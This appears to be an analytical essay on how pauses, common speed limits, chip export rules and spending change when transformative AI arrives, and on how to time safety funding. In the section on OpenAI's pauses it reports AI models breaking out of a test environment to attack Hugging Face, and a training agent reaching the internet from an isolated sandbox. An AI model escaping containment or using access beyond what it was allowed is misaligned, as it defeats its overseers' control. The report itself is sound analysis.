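For the cut to 1 percent, the square root of 50 is 7.07. Multiplying by 1.83 and adding one gives 13.9, which is about 2 to the power 3.8, and 12 times 3.8 is 45.6. A laboratory that cuts its research share by 98 percent therefore makes the period only two and a half times as long. By the end, its total compute has grown almost 200-fold, and 1 percent of that is nearly four times what it used for research at the start, before the cut.

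Stopping the growth of compute would slow progress much more. If the laboratory kept research at 50 percent but got no new chips after the first day, the period would last about 32 months, the same as if it had cut research to 6 percent. If it cut research to 1 percent, the period would last almost 19 years without new chips, compared with less than four years with them. In this model, an actor that controls the supply of chips has far more influence over the date than a laboratory that controls only how it uses them.

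A pause causes more delay if it comes late. If a laboratory stops all capability research for the first 12 months and then resumes at full speed, it finishes only about five months late, because it resumes with four times the compute. If it pauses for 12 months just before it would have finished, it finishes almost 12 months late. However, people who want to use a late pause would have to judge correctly when the laboratory was close to finishing.

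The square root and the doubling of compute every six months are both assumptions. Gan also assumed that research becomes ten times as productive over the period and took the 18 months from the AI Futures Project's scenario. The exponent matters less than one might expect, because a higher exponent increases both the slowdown from the cut and the speedup from growing compute. With an exponent of 0.2 instead of 0.5, a cut to 1 percent would stretch the period to about 33 months, and with an exponent of one, to about 51.

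The growth assumption is more doubtful because it treats the supply of chips as independent of progress. Investors pay for new data centres partly because they expect better models. If models improved much more slowly, investors might pay for fewer chips, and the delay would then be longer than the formula gives.

### Three laboratories and a common rule

A laboratory with rivals has less reason to slow down than the industry as a whole. In Gan's model, three laboratories compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe caused by any of them would ruin all three. Each gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but counts only its own share of the danger its speed adds. A one-year lead over a rival multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning the prize against that rival by 2.5.

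Three racing laboratories put 50 percent of their compute into research and finish in 18 months. If a common rule set the same research share for all three, chosen to give the best result for the three together, they would finish in 69 months. No laboratory could then gain an advantage by finishing earlier than the others, because they would all finish together.

Achieving this requires an extreme rule that limits research to 0.06 percent of compute, a cut of more than 99.8 percent. Total compute would grow about 2,900-fold over 69 months, and the rule would have to hold while almost all of that compute was available for other uses. A milder rule, which allows at most 12 months of delay, would still cut the research share to 7.7 percent.

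The 69-month figure also depends on how dangerous full speed is. Gan assumed a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, another figure from the AI Futures Project. With a 25 percent chance, the best common share rises to 0.72 percent, and the arrival formula gives about 48 months. Even then, the rule more than doubles the length of the period.

One laboratory acting alone achieves much less. If it drops to 0.06 percent, its two rivals slow down a little, from 50 to 35 percent, because they have one fewer serious competitor. By the arrival formula, they finish after about 20 months, so the restrained laboratory has given up the race and delayed the first arrival by two months. Gan finds that its restraint still achieves 27 percent of the risk reduction the common rule would bring, but most of this comes from its own models being less dangerous and very little from delaying its rivals. If it drops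 only to 10 percent, the rivals finish about two weeks later than they otherwise would.

The number of competitors also matters. Two racing laboratories would take almost 28 months, while four or five would take less than 15. This result depends on how the danger from each laboratory adds up. Under another assumption Gan considers, laboratories beyond the third need not make the others go faster.

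Gan's most surprising result is that perfect sharing of knowledge would remove the reason to race. If every laboratory published all its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would choose the same slow pace as under the common rule. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave things out. Publication also helps competitors abroad, whom this version of the model does not include.

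Gan imposed the 50 percent share and then chose the strength of the competition so that racing laboratories would pick it. The 18 months are therefore not evidence that laboratories race at that speed. The useful result is the comparison between the rules, but it omits factors that could change it, such as revenue from customers during the period and laboratories adjusting their speed as they watch each other.

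### OpenAI's two pauses

During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their closed environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, gave this incident as one reason for slowing down. The other reason was preliminary evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might reach the "critical" level for hacking ability under the company's safety rules.

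OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it secured the computers they ran on. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and left many other Astra jobs suspended. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the stricter standards caused significant costs and delays to frontier research, and the new monitoring added about 20 percent to the compute used by the activity it covered. Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* calls the slowdown one of the first times an AI developer has publicly held back a model over security.

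The second pause came in September, after an AI agent in training got onto the web from an environment meant to have no internet access and reached another company's chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI announced the pause in late September and later resumed training without internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* gives October 1 as the restart date.

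These pauses are good evidence that a leading company can stop its own training within days, even under commercial pressure. OpenAI was under such pressure in August. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue grew 18 percent in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's passed $11.5 billion, and that some shareholders were disappointed.

The pauses are much weaker evidence about the date of transformative AI. Sam Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the August pause would affect later ones. A two-week pause at the start of Gan's period would delay its end by about five days. The larger run stayed on hold for longer, but OpenAI used some of the time for smaller training runs and tests, which may have sped up later work. Nobody outside the company can say how much sooner its next models would have been ready without the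 pauses.

A company's reasons for pausing are also hard to check. 刘 reports that some observers suspected marketing, while others wondered whether "paused for safety" might become a way to explain a training run that had gone badly. From outside the company, these explanations would be hard to tell apart.

A company can also slow its releases without slowing its research. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new requirements slow the pace of releases and that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Elon Musk, who runs the rival xAI, thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model delays its effect on the economy, but if staff use it for research, its successor may arrive just as soon.

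### Proposals to limit everyone

OpenAI did not expect to slow the field alone. Altman says in The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* that the entire field will have to coordinate on shared safety standards, and that OpenAI will act unilaterally in the meantime. ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 technology employees had by then signed a petition asking the US government to support a coordinated slowdown. In a June interview covered by Quartz, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had compared the industry to a car with a gas pedal and no brake.

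Amodei's September plan has three steps. First, each company lets outside evaluators work inside it with employee-level access, so that others can check what it is doing. Next, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, their governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and OpenAI soon said it would do the same. Amodei warned that some kinds of coordination in the second step are legally difficult and need government support, since competition law generally restricts rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

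In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still rejected stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but he asked for a law with speed limits to prevent fully automated self-improvement. He also rejected the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the danger depends on how people build it. Someone could accept this argument about risk and still think that nobody can control when transformative AI arrives, but his proposal for speed limits makes sense only if people can also change the arrival date.

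The proposal shows that some of the people best placed to judge believe a joint slowdown is possible. It has not yet slowed anyone, and its supporters have an interest in it, because a limit that binds everyone equally would let the leading companies keep their lead. Governments were less keen than the companies. Alberto reports that President Trump refused a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. So far the two governments have agreed on much less. In a footnote, Amodei welcomes American steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

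Pachocki more specifically proposes common limits on pretraining loss. Developers might, for instance, have to find a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning before they could pass the first limit and set the next. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities once loss on OpenAI's code falls to about 0.68 to 0.70, so the first limit would presumably have to be above that range.

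A limit on loss has the advantage over a limit on compute that it applies to the result of pretraining, so it restricts a developer with a new method as much as one with more chips. But OpenAI lists serious weaknesses. Developers train and test on different data, which makes their figures hard to compare. Near the unknown floor for loss, a small improvement could mean a large gain in ability. The limit would also have missed the gains from reasoning models such as o1. Developers would have to accept the limit first, and Hindustan Times questions whether Anthropic and the companies that publish their models' weights would do so.

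The one agreement that companies have signed does not limit how fast they develop AI. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for each company to have controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the results. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it doesn't name a common auditor or a testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as telling companies to press ahead, stay optimistic and police themselves.

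The accord therefore doesn't show whether a government can slow AI, because this one didn't try. But it does show that a government can bring the main American developers together for talks within weeks of a public alarm, and a later speed limit would also need outside auditors. Gan expects no effect on the pace, since each laboratory gains as much from speed as before. In the model, safety spending can even make the race faster. If every laboratory had to put 25 percent of its compute into safety, they would see the race as less dangerous and put all the rest into research, which would shorten the period from 18 months to about 16 under the arrival formula. No real company could accept leaving no compute for customers, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

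### Chips and competitors abroad

Governments have more direct control over chips. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese laboratories had been able to use Nvidia's chips in overseas data centres without importing them. *The Business Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost that access entirely.

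If each release brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot's pace would halve. With an elasticity of 0.5, losing three quarters of its research compute would have this effect. Such a large effect would be hard to reconcile with Gan's model, in which the follower at first gets only 19 percent of its progress from its own research. If that follower lost three quarters of its research compute, its initial pace would fall by less than 10 percent. However, copying a leader's methods also takes compute, so the model may understate how much a follower needs chips.

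Moonshot's estimate is a forecast from a company that wants the rule removed, and the rule was only weeks old in early December. The estimate is some evidence that one government can slow laboratories in another country against their will. But the rule affects laboratories that are behind. The American laboratories ahead of them lose nothing under it and might even gain some of the chips.

The rule could still help slow the frontier indirectly. Gan finds that a leader has more time to spare if the follower does less research of its own, and Amodei's plan includes both continued export controls and talks with China. A government might use the extra time to slow down, or it might just keep the longer lead.

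An agreement between the two countries would weaken over time for the same reason that a laboratory's restraint does. In one of Gan's examples, both sides pause but keep adding compute. At the start, a follower that cheats needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. After two years it needs less than six, so inspectors have to detect cheating sooner, which requires more thorough monitoring. In month 19, the catch-up time falls below about seven months, and monitoring begins to cost more than the countries gain by cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 32, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

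The AI Futures Project has proposed a pause from 2035 to 2040. By Gan's figures, it would fail long before 2040 unless monitoring became much cheaper or the two countries also stopped adding chips. Those figures, given in months, are only examples because they rest on assumed payoffs for the two countries. The need for inspection is less speculative. Gan points out that the limits on American and Soviet missiles and the ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer both had terms the parties could check.

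### If the next advance is cheap

Most of these measures limit compute, so they are less effective if progress comes from ideas that need little of it. Byrnes's missing algorithm, which somebody might find with toy models, is the clearest example. The problem also arises for language models, because better methods let a developer do more under the same limit.

Suppose transformative AI requires a thousand times today's effective compute, and training compute grows fourfold a year. A government then caps training runs at today's size, but better methods keep improving efficiency as before.

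| Yearly gain from better methods | Time without the cap | Time with the cap | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 2.8 years | 6.3 years | 3.5 years |
| Sixfold | 2.2 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Sixtyfold | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 0.4 years |

The cap always delays arrival, but the delay is shorter when methods improve faster. If Kaplan is right that algorithmic progress has dominated in recent years, the first row probably overstates the delay. The cap would also need frequent tightening, since an amount of compute that is harmless this year could train a dangerous system three years from now.

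Researchers need compute to find better methods. They have to test ideas, most of which fail, and the most important gains may appear only in large models, as Gundlach and colleagues' results on the transformer suggest. A cap that covered experiments as well as final training runs would therefore slow the search for better methods too. If it cut the yearly gain from sixfold to about 2.4-fold, which is half as fast on a logarithmic scale, arrival would take 7.7 years instead of 3.9. Whether a limit covers experiments could therefore matter more than how low it is. But a limit on experiments would also be harder to enforce, because a thousand small experiments are easier to hide among ordinary work than one enormous training run.

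Pachocki takes a middle position on how much compute new ideas require. He notes that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does, but also that researchers have often missed simple insights for years. He thinks AI systems could find many such insights about pretraining as soon as 2027. Those systems would need a great deal of compute to run, so a limit on compute could delay even simple insights if large AI systems were the ones looking for them. It would do little to stop others from copying an idea that a person had already found and using it on whatever chips they were allowed to keep.

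## Spending to change the date of arrival

A funder who wants transformative AI sooner can add to what the world already spends and estimate how much time the extra money will save. Two people who agree on how strongly progress responds to spending will get almost the same estimate, even if one thinks progress is steady and the other thinks it is random.

### What a billion dollars does to the date

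Suppose the world spends a constant $800 billion a year on AI, a round figure. International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* puts the 2026 capital spending of the first four companies at more than $720 billion, and Oracle plans to spend $90 to $95 billion in its 2027 financial year. Most, but not all, of that money goes to AI. These figures cover data centres, chips and other equipment, but exclude researchers' salaries and all spending by other companies.

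Now add $1 billion, once. If arrival needs a fixed total of effort, let *Z* be the amount the world still has to spend, *R* the yearly spending and *X* the extra money. Arrival would have taken *Z*/*R* years and now takes (*Z* − *X*)/*R*, so

time saved = *X*/*R* = 1/800 of a year, or about 11 hours

If arrival is random at a rate proportional to spending, the rate is *aR*, and the average wait is 1/(*aR*) years. The extra money adds a chance of about *aX* that the breakthrough comes now. If it does, it saves the whole average wait, so

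expected time saved = *aX* × 1/(*aR*) = *X*/*R*

The expected saving is again 11 hours. With a ten-year average wait, the extra billion buys a 1 in 8,000 chance of saving ten years. If the problem is five times as hard, it buys a 1 in 40,000 chance of saving fifty years. Success is less likely on a harder problem but saves proportionally more time, so the expected saving stays the same.

The results agree because a random search of this kind is equivalent to spending toward a fixed but unknown total, like the position of the right code in the burglar's list. Whatever the total is, an extra billion dollars brings it a billion closer. Cotton-Barratt's estimate of the value of an extra dollar rests on the same reasoning.

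On the steady view, the billion is certain to save 11 hours, while on the random view it has a 1 in 8,000 chance of saving any time at all. A funder who cares only about the average should be indifferent between the two, and in neither case could anyone tell afterwards what the money had done.

### Diminishing returns and growing budgets

If the pace of progress has an elasticity *e* with respect to spending, the saving becomes *e* × *X*/*R*, whether progress is steady or arrives at random. If *e* is zero, spending does not affect the pace, and the billion saves no time in either case.

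Growing budgets reduce the effect further. If spending grows by 50 percent a year and a fixed total takes five years to reach, the world will be spending about $6.1 trillion a year by the end. An extra billion dollars today then brings arrival forward by only 1.4 hours, the time it takes to spend a billion at that rate. In a random search with the same growth and a five-year average wait, the expected saving is about 2.2 hours, because the breakthrough might come early, when a billion dollars is a larger share of spending.

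| Assumptions | Expected time saved by an extra $1 billion |
|---|---|
| Constant budget, fixed total or random arrival | 11 hours |
| The same, with an elasticity of 0.5 | 5.5 hours |
| The same, with an elasticity of 0.1 | 1.1 hours |
| 50 percent yearly growth, fixed total, arrival after five years | 1.4 hours |
| 50 percent yearly growth, random arrival, five-year average wait | 2.2 hours |
| A rate that ignores spending | None |

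Growth also affects when to give. If the total needed is fixed, a billion dollars in the fourth year saves as much time as a billion today, so a funder could invest the money and give more later. If progress is a random search, the breakthrough may happen before the funder gives the money.

Spending has lately grown much faster than 50 percent a year. *Big Tech hyperscalers will spend $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the four biggest spenders went from just over $200 billion in 2024 to nearly $700 billion in 2026. This growth can hardly last. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that all AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of world output, and argues that growth at the recent pace would soon require AI to transform the economy. NDTV Profit's *Reverse Crowding Out* reports ICICI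 Bank researchers' forecast that five companies will spend $729 billion in 2026, $1.07 trillion in 2027, and then roughly $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. If this forecast is right and a fixed total is reached in 2030, the extra billion brings that date forward by about 7 hours.

A larger uncertainty is which spending to count. A data centre used to answer customers' questions does little to bring transformative AI closer, at least directly. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute, at least $5.93 billion of it on training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At an annual rate, that $5.93 billion is about $12 billion, or 1.5 percent of the $800 billion. If research spending at all the leading laboratories totals $100 billion a year, which is only a guess, an extra billion for research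 would bring transformative AI about three and a half days closer.

That probably overstates the effect. Data centres generate the revenue that pays for research, and some of them will later run experiments. Research budgets are also growing very fast. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025, about a third of the yearly rate in early 2026, though the two figures may not cover the same uses.

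### Neglected and parallel approaches

Fortune (2026) described the biggest companies' spending as concentrated on scaling up AI compute, with a much narrower mix of strategic bets than before. If the missing insight lies outside scaling, most of the $800 billion is not funding the search for it.

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that transformative AI depends entirely on an approach that gets $100 million a year. A $1 million grant adds 1 percent to a year's work on that approach, so the expected time saved is 1 percent of 1 percent of a year, or 53 minutes. The same grant to the main effort saves 39 seconds. The main effort gets 8,000 times as much money, so with equal elasticities, a small grant saves more time if it goes to the neglected approach, as long as the chance that transformative AI depends on that approach is above 1 in 8,000.

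Byrnes would put the chance for the kind of research he has in mind far above 1 percent. But a funder has to find the right approach, and there may be hundreds of neglected ones. Many get little money because well-informed people looked at them and were not impressed. If the 1 percent is spread evenly over a hundred approaches of this size, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance, and a grant to any of them is slightly worse than a grant to the main effort.

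The gain is also smaller if the main effort might succeed anyway. Suppose the neglected approach, if it works at all, would take ten years on average, and the main effort would take five. With both under way, the first success would come after about 3.3 years on average. An immediate success would therefore save only 3.3 years, and the expected saving from the grant falls from 53 minutes to about 18. A small field may also be unable to use much money. A million dollars might pay for a few more researchers, but a billion would be ten times the field's yearly budget, and most of it would probably go to people who had never worked on the problem.

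Whether progress is random affects how a funder should divide a large budget. Suppose there are four equally promising approaches, any one of which would be enough to produce transformative AI, and the elasticity of progress to spending is 0.5 within each. An approach with a quarter of the budget then moves at half the pace it would with all of it. If each approach needs a known, fixed amount of work, splitting the budget equally doubles the wait compared with funding only one. If each instead succeeds at random and independently of the others, splitting the budget halves the expected wait, because the four half-rates add up to twice the rate of a single fully funded approach.

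Parallel work also protects against choosing a bad approach. If each of the four has an independent 50 percent chance of being unworkable, a funder who backs one has a 50 percent chance of getting nothing, compared with 6 percent for backing all four. The Manhattan Project reduced its risk this way by funding both uranium and plutonium. This is harder to do when an approach works only at great scale, because training four models on a quarter of the compute each may reveal nothing about what one large model would do.

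### When other people's money moves too

The 11-hour estimate applies if nobody else changes their plans. Cotton-Barratt thought this was roughly right in the very short term, but that over a longer period new money might attract other funders or lead them to withdraw. The billion would save 6.6 hours if each extra dollar led others to withdraw 40 cents, and 33 hours if each extra dollar attracted two more.

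Spending probably attracts the most further investment when it pays for a demonstration. Companies learned from AlexNet, for example, where to spend, but they learn nothing new from one more billion-dollar data centre. Further investment also depends on investors' mood. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* cites a November 2026 survey in which 52 percent of fund managers expected at least one of the biggest builders of AI data centres to announce a spending cut within six months. A striking result might prevent such a cut, and a costly failure might cause one.

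Chips are a more immediate constraint. Epoch AI found that supply was tight in 2026 and that the hourly price of an AI chip had risen by about 30 percent. When factories cannot produce more, a laboratory with an extra billion gets its chips by outbidding another buyer. If that buyer is a rival laboratory with equally good experiments to run, the arrival date hardly changes. But Epoch AI also estimated that the five best-equipped developers used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so the other buyer might instead be a company that uses chips to select advertisements. In that case, the purchase increases the compute available for research.

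Some of the displaced money comes from outside AI. The ICICI researchers estimate that AI companies and their suppliers will borrow $489 to $570 billion in 2026, competing with governments for long-term loans. On the other hand, Cotton-Barratt counts the money that an earlier solution would free up. If the world reached its goal 11 hours sooner and then stopped searching, it would save 11 hours of spending, which exactly equals the billion spent. This saving is doubtful for AI, because companies would be unlikely to stop building data centres as soon as transformative AI arrived.

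A funder who wants a later date can try to get others to spend less. If a $10 million campaign had a 1 percent chance of halving the world's AI spending for one year, the expected delay would be 44 hours, while $10 million of extra research would bring arrival forward by less than 7 minutes. The 1 percent is invented, but the campaign would move the date further than the research at any chance above 1 in 40,000. This large effect per dollar explains why advocacy attracts people who think arrival should come later, but it also makes mistakes more harmful. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists more than a dozen ways a campaign for a pause could do harm. For example, a pause might come too early and make people unwilling to pause again, or it might drive the work into military programmes. Spending could also rebound afterwards, which would cancel part of the delay.

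### What the company gains and what everyone gains

Companies that spend a billion dollars on AI do so to earn revenue and stay ahead of competitors, not to make transformative AI arrive 11 hours sooner. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from 40 cents in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. That return does not depend on how much Anthropic's spending changes the arrival date.

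In Gan's model of three racing laboratories, each laboratory's incentives differ greatly from the group's. A laboratory that raises the share of its compute spent on research from 50 to 51 percent finishes about three days earlier. It would accept a month's delay only if that removed a hazard of at least 8.3 percent, where hazard is the danger of catastrophe added up over time, whereas the three deciding together would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25 percent.

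That 0.25 percent is the ordinary discount for waiting a month for a reward. Another 0.5 points of each laboratory's demand arise because it counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates. The remaining 7.5 come from the contest for commercial leadership. A laboratory that arrives first takes the prize from the others, so this part of its gain adds nothing to the three laboratories' combined gain. The 7.5 is derived from an assumed racing speed, not measured. The model also leaves out what customers and the rest of the public stand to gain or lose, so even the pace that suits all three laboratories could be too slow or too fast.

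### Whether sooner is better

A funder has to know what arriving an hour sooner is worth. Bostrom argues for an earlier arrival based on the interests of people already alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day. If arrival ended those deaths at once, arriving 11 hours sooner would save about 78,000 people, at roughly $13,000 each. If budgets grew and the spending saved 1.4 hours, the cost would be nearly $100,000 each. Both figures are optimistic, since new treatments would take time to reach people.

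Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence held everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it now raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below 97 percent.

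This compares launching now with never launching, which few people propose. When Bostrom assumes that safety improves over time, the best plan is often to wait, usually for less than ten years. The best wait is shorter if safety improves very quickly, because the danger is soon low, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI sooner than it would otherwise arrive, then pause for months or a few years while researchers study the real system. Under that plan, an extra dollar for capability research can be useful, but only if the pause actually happens.

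His model probably exaggerates the harm of a short delay. It converts 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of one in 40, or 2.5 percent a year, but the actual rate, 170,000 deaths a day, is only about 0.75 percent of the world's population a year. If the risk at launch is 20 percent, a one-year delay in the model has to cut that risk by about 2 percentage points to be worthwhile, while a little over half a point is enough at the actual death rate.

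Critics of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* object more to its premise than to its calculations. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as a case for rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. In an online discussion, another critic predicted that people would quote the paper as a general argument for acceleration. A reply defended its exclusive focus on existing people as one component of a fuller moral view, not as the right view all things considered.

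Bostrom had reached a very different conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which counted everyone who might ever live. If civilisation could last a billion years, a year's delay loses a billionth of the future, while one percentage point of extinction risk loses, on average, a hundredth of it. Removing that point of risk would justify a delay of up to ten million years.

If we count only the lives of people now alive, using the extra billion dollars to bring arrival forward by 11 hours is worthwhile if doing so raises the chance that everyone dies by less than about 1 in 100,000. If we also count a billion years of future people, the limit is 1 in 800 billion.

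*The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024) gets a wide range of answers about how much AI risk is acceptable, even though it doesn't change whose lives count. In the 2023 working paper, AI raises economic growth from 2 to 10 percent a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. The highest acceptable risk depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

| γ | Highest acceptable risk if AI only speeds up growth | Highest acceptable risk if AI also halves the death rate |
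|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35 percent | 57 percent |
| 2 | 4.9 percent | 29 percent |
| 3 | 1.9 percent | 26.5 percent |

With γ at 2 or more, there is a ceiling on how good wealth can make a life, so even infinite wealth would justify an extinction risk of at most 7 percent. Longer lives have no such ceiling in the model, and they raise the acceptable risk far more. Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk. With infinite wealth and γ at 2, it lowers it from 7 to 3 percent if AI leaves the death rate unchanged, but raises it from 30 to 91 percent if AI halves the death rate, because future generations would live longer too. Jones treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people, and many would disagree.

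Jones considers whether to use AI but not when. Houlden (2024) extended the model to include pauses. After correcting a coding error in 2025, Houlden found that some pauses were better than no pause.

Whether progress is random has little effect on these judgements. Suppose the risk at launch is 20 percent today and falls by a tenth each year, and arrival is ten years away on average. The extra billion then adds about 1 in 110,000 to the chance of catastrophe if the total is fixed, and about 1 in 80,000 if arrival is random, because an early breakthrough would come while the risk was still high. The difference could change a close decision, but the limits of the two moral standards differ by a factor of several million. If earlier arrival does harm, every benefit in this calculation becomes a harm, and the grant to a neglected approach that looked 80 times as good as the main effort does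 80 times as much damage.

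## Spending on safety research before arrival

Most funders of safety research have very little influence over when transformative AI arrives, but the research has to be ready by then. Suppose the average wait is ten years. If the date is fixed, a safety programme that needs five years will finish in time, and one that needs twelve years will not. If arrival is random at a constant rate of 10 percent a year, a programme that needs *t* years finishes in time with probability exp(−*t*/10), which is 61 percent for the five-year programme and 30 percent for the twelve-year one.

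If transformative AI needs several random steps, the chances fall between these extremes. The average wait is ten years in every row.

| How transformative AI arrives | Five-year programme finishes in time | Twelve-year programme finishes in time |
|---|---|---|
| On a fixed date | Certain | Impossible |
| After 100 equal random steps | Almost certain | 3 percent |
| After 10 equal random steps | 97 percent | 24 percent |
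| After one random step | 61 percent | 30 percent |

Compared with a fixed date, random arrival therefore makes short programmes less likely to finish in time and long ones more likely. A funder who is sure of the fixed date should not fund the twelve-year programme. A funder who expects a single random breakthrough should prefer the twelve-year programme to the five-year one if they cost the same and the longer programme's results would be more than twice as valuable.

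### The arrival rate as a discount rate

With a constant arrival rate of 10 percent a year, each year of delay lowers the chance that a result is ready in time by about 9.5 percent. The arrival rate works like a discount rate, which investors use to value a later payment below an immediate one. If a funder earns 5 percent a year on savings, a dollar saved for a year buys 5 percent more research, but that research is 9.5 percent less likely to be ready in time, so the funder loses about 5 percent on average by waiting.

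If the arrival date is fixed at ten years away, the funder can wait five years, let the money grow by 28 percent, and still complete the five-year programme. If arrival is random, the same wait cuts the chance of finishing in time from 61 to 37 percent.

Even if the arrival date were known, saving money for a late push would be less attractive than the interest earned suggests. If safety research has an elasticity of 0.5, spending ten years' budget in the final year produces only as much progress as about 3.2 years of ordinary spending. Organisations also need time to expand, which Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives as a reason to build up the field early. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes a staff shortage at the same funder. Finding people to fill gaps that nobody has applied to fill takes far more staff time per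 dollar than its other grantmaking.

AI systems could loosen these limits, because a funder can buy their labour much faster than it can recruit and train people. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* proposes that funders spend $1 billion to $50 billion a year on AI safety within two to three years, partly by paying for automated research. If that works, saving for a late push becomes more reasonable. But it requires AI systems that are capable and trustworthy enough to do safety research some time before transformative AI arrives.

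Because nobody knows the arrival rate, the discount rate falls over time. Suppose a funder thinks 5 percent and 20 percent a year are equally likely. The discount rate starts at 12.5 percent, but if ten years pass without an arrival, the lower rate becomes more plausible and the discount rate drops to 7.7 percent. A twelve-year programme has a 32 percent chance of finishing before arrival, compared with 22 percent if the rate were known to be 12.5 percent. Funders who are unsure about the rate should therefore be somewhat more willing to pay for slow research than if they were certain of the average rate.

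### Which arrival dates to plan for

One reason to delay safety research is that people know more about a problem when it is close. In a 2014 article for the Global Priorities Project, Toby Ord called this effect nearsightedness. Someone might spend a decade on one approach to AI safety and then learn that it was the wrong one, or that others would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

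Other work is worth more if people do it early. Changing a field's direction is easier while the field is small, skills learned early are useful for longer, and an hour spent recruiting might bring in a hundred hours of later work. Ord also noted that some research has to go through many stages in order, so a field can't leave all of it until the end, though of these reasons he was least certain how much this one mattered.

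Ord advised concentrating on direction and growth for about a decade and on specific research after that. His advice relied on surveys in which the median dates for roughly human-level AI were 2040 and 2050, then 25 to 35 years away. If arrival is random, nobody can tell when the last few years before it have begun, so waiting until the timing is clearer is risky. A funder in 2026 who expects transformative AI by 2030 has little time for recruitment to produce results.

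The following year, Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that an uncertain date is itself a reason to do more specific research early. If AI comes late, many other people will have had time to work on safety. If it comes soon, only people already working on the problem can help, and each piece of work makes a larger difference because there is less of it. With logarithmic returns, the value of preparing for an early arrival relative to a late one is

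(*p*ₛ/*p*ₗ) × (*n*ₛ/*n*ₗ) × (*r*ₗ/*r*ₛ)

The letter *s* (soon) stands for AI that arrives within 20 years, and *l* (later) for AI that arrives in 20 to 70 years. For each case, *p* is its probability, *n* is how relevant today's work would be to it, and *r* is the total work the problem will have received by then.

Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. The median ratios were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work aimed at an early arrival was about three times as valuable as work aimed at a late one, even though an early arrival was much less likely. In a second model, work done today permanently attracts more work, and the value of new work depends on how much each problem has already received. This model gave a ratio of about 0.66, which favours work aimed at a late arrival. Cotton-Barratt designed the two models to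 err in opposite directions and thought the truth was probably somewhere between them.

The estimates came from five to eight people and varied widely, from 1.4 to 30 for the ratio of total work. But if arrival within 20 years now looks as likely as arrival in the following 50, and nothing else has changed, the models give ratios of 15 and 3. Both then favour preparing for an early arrival.

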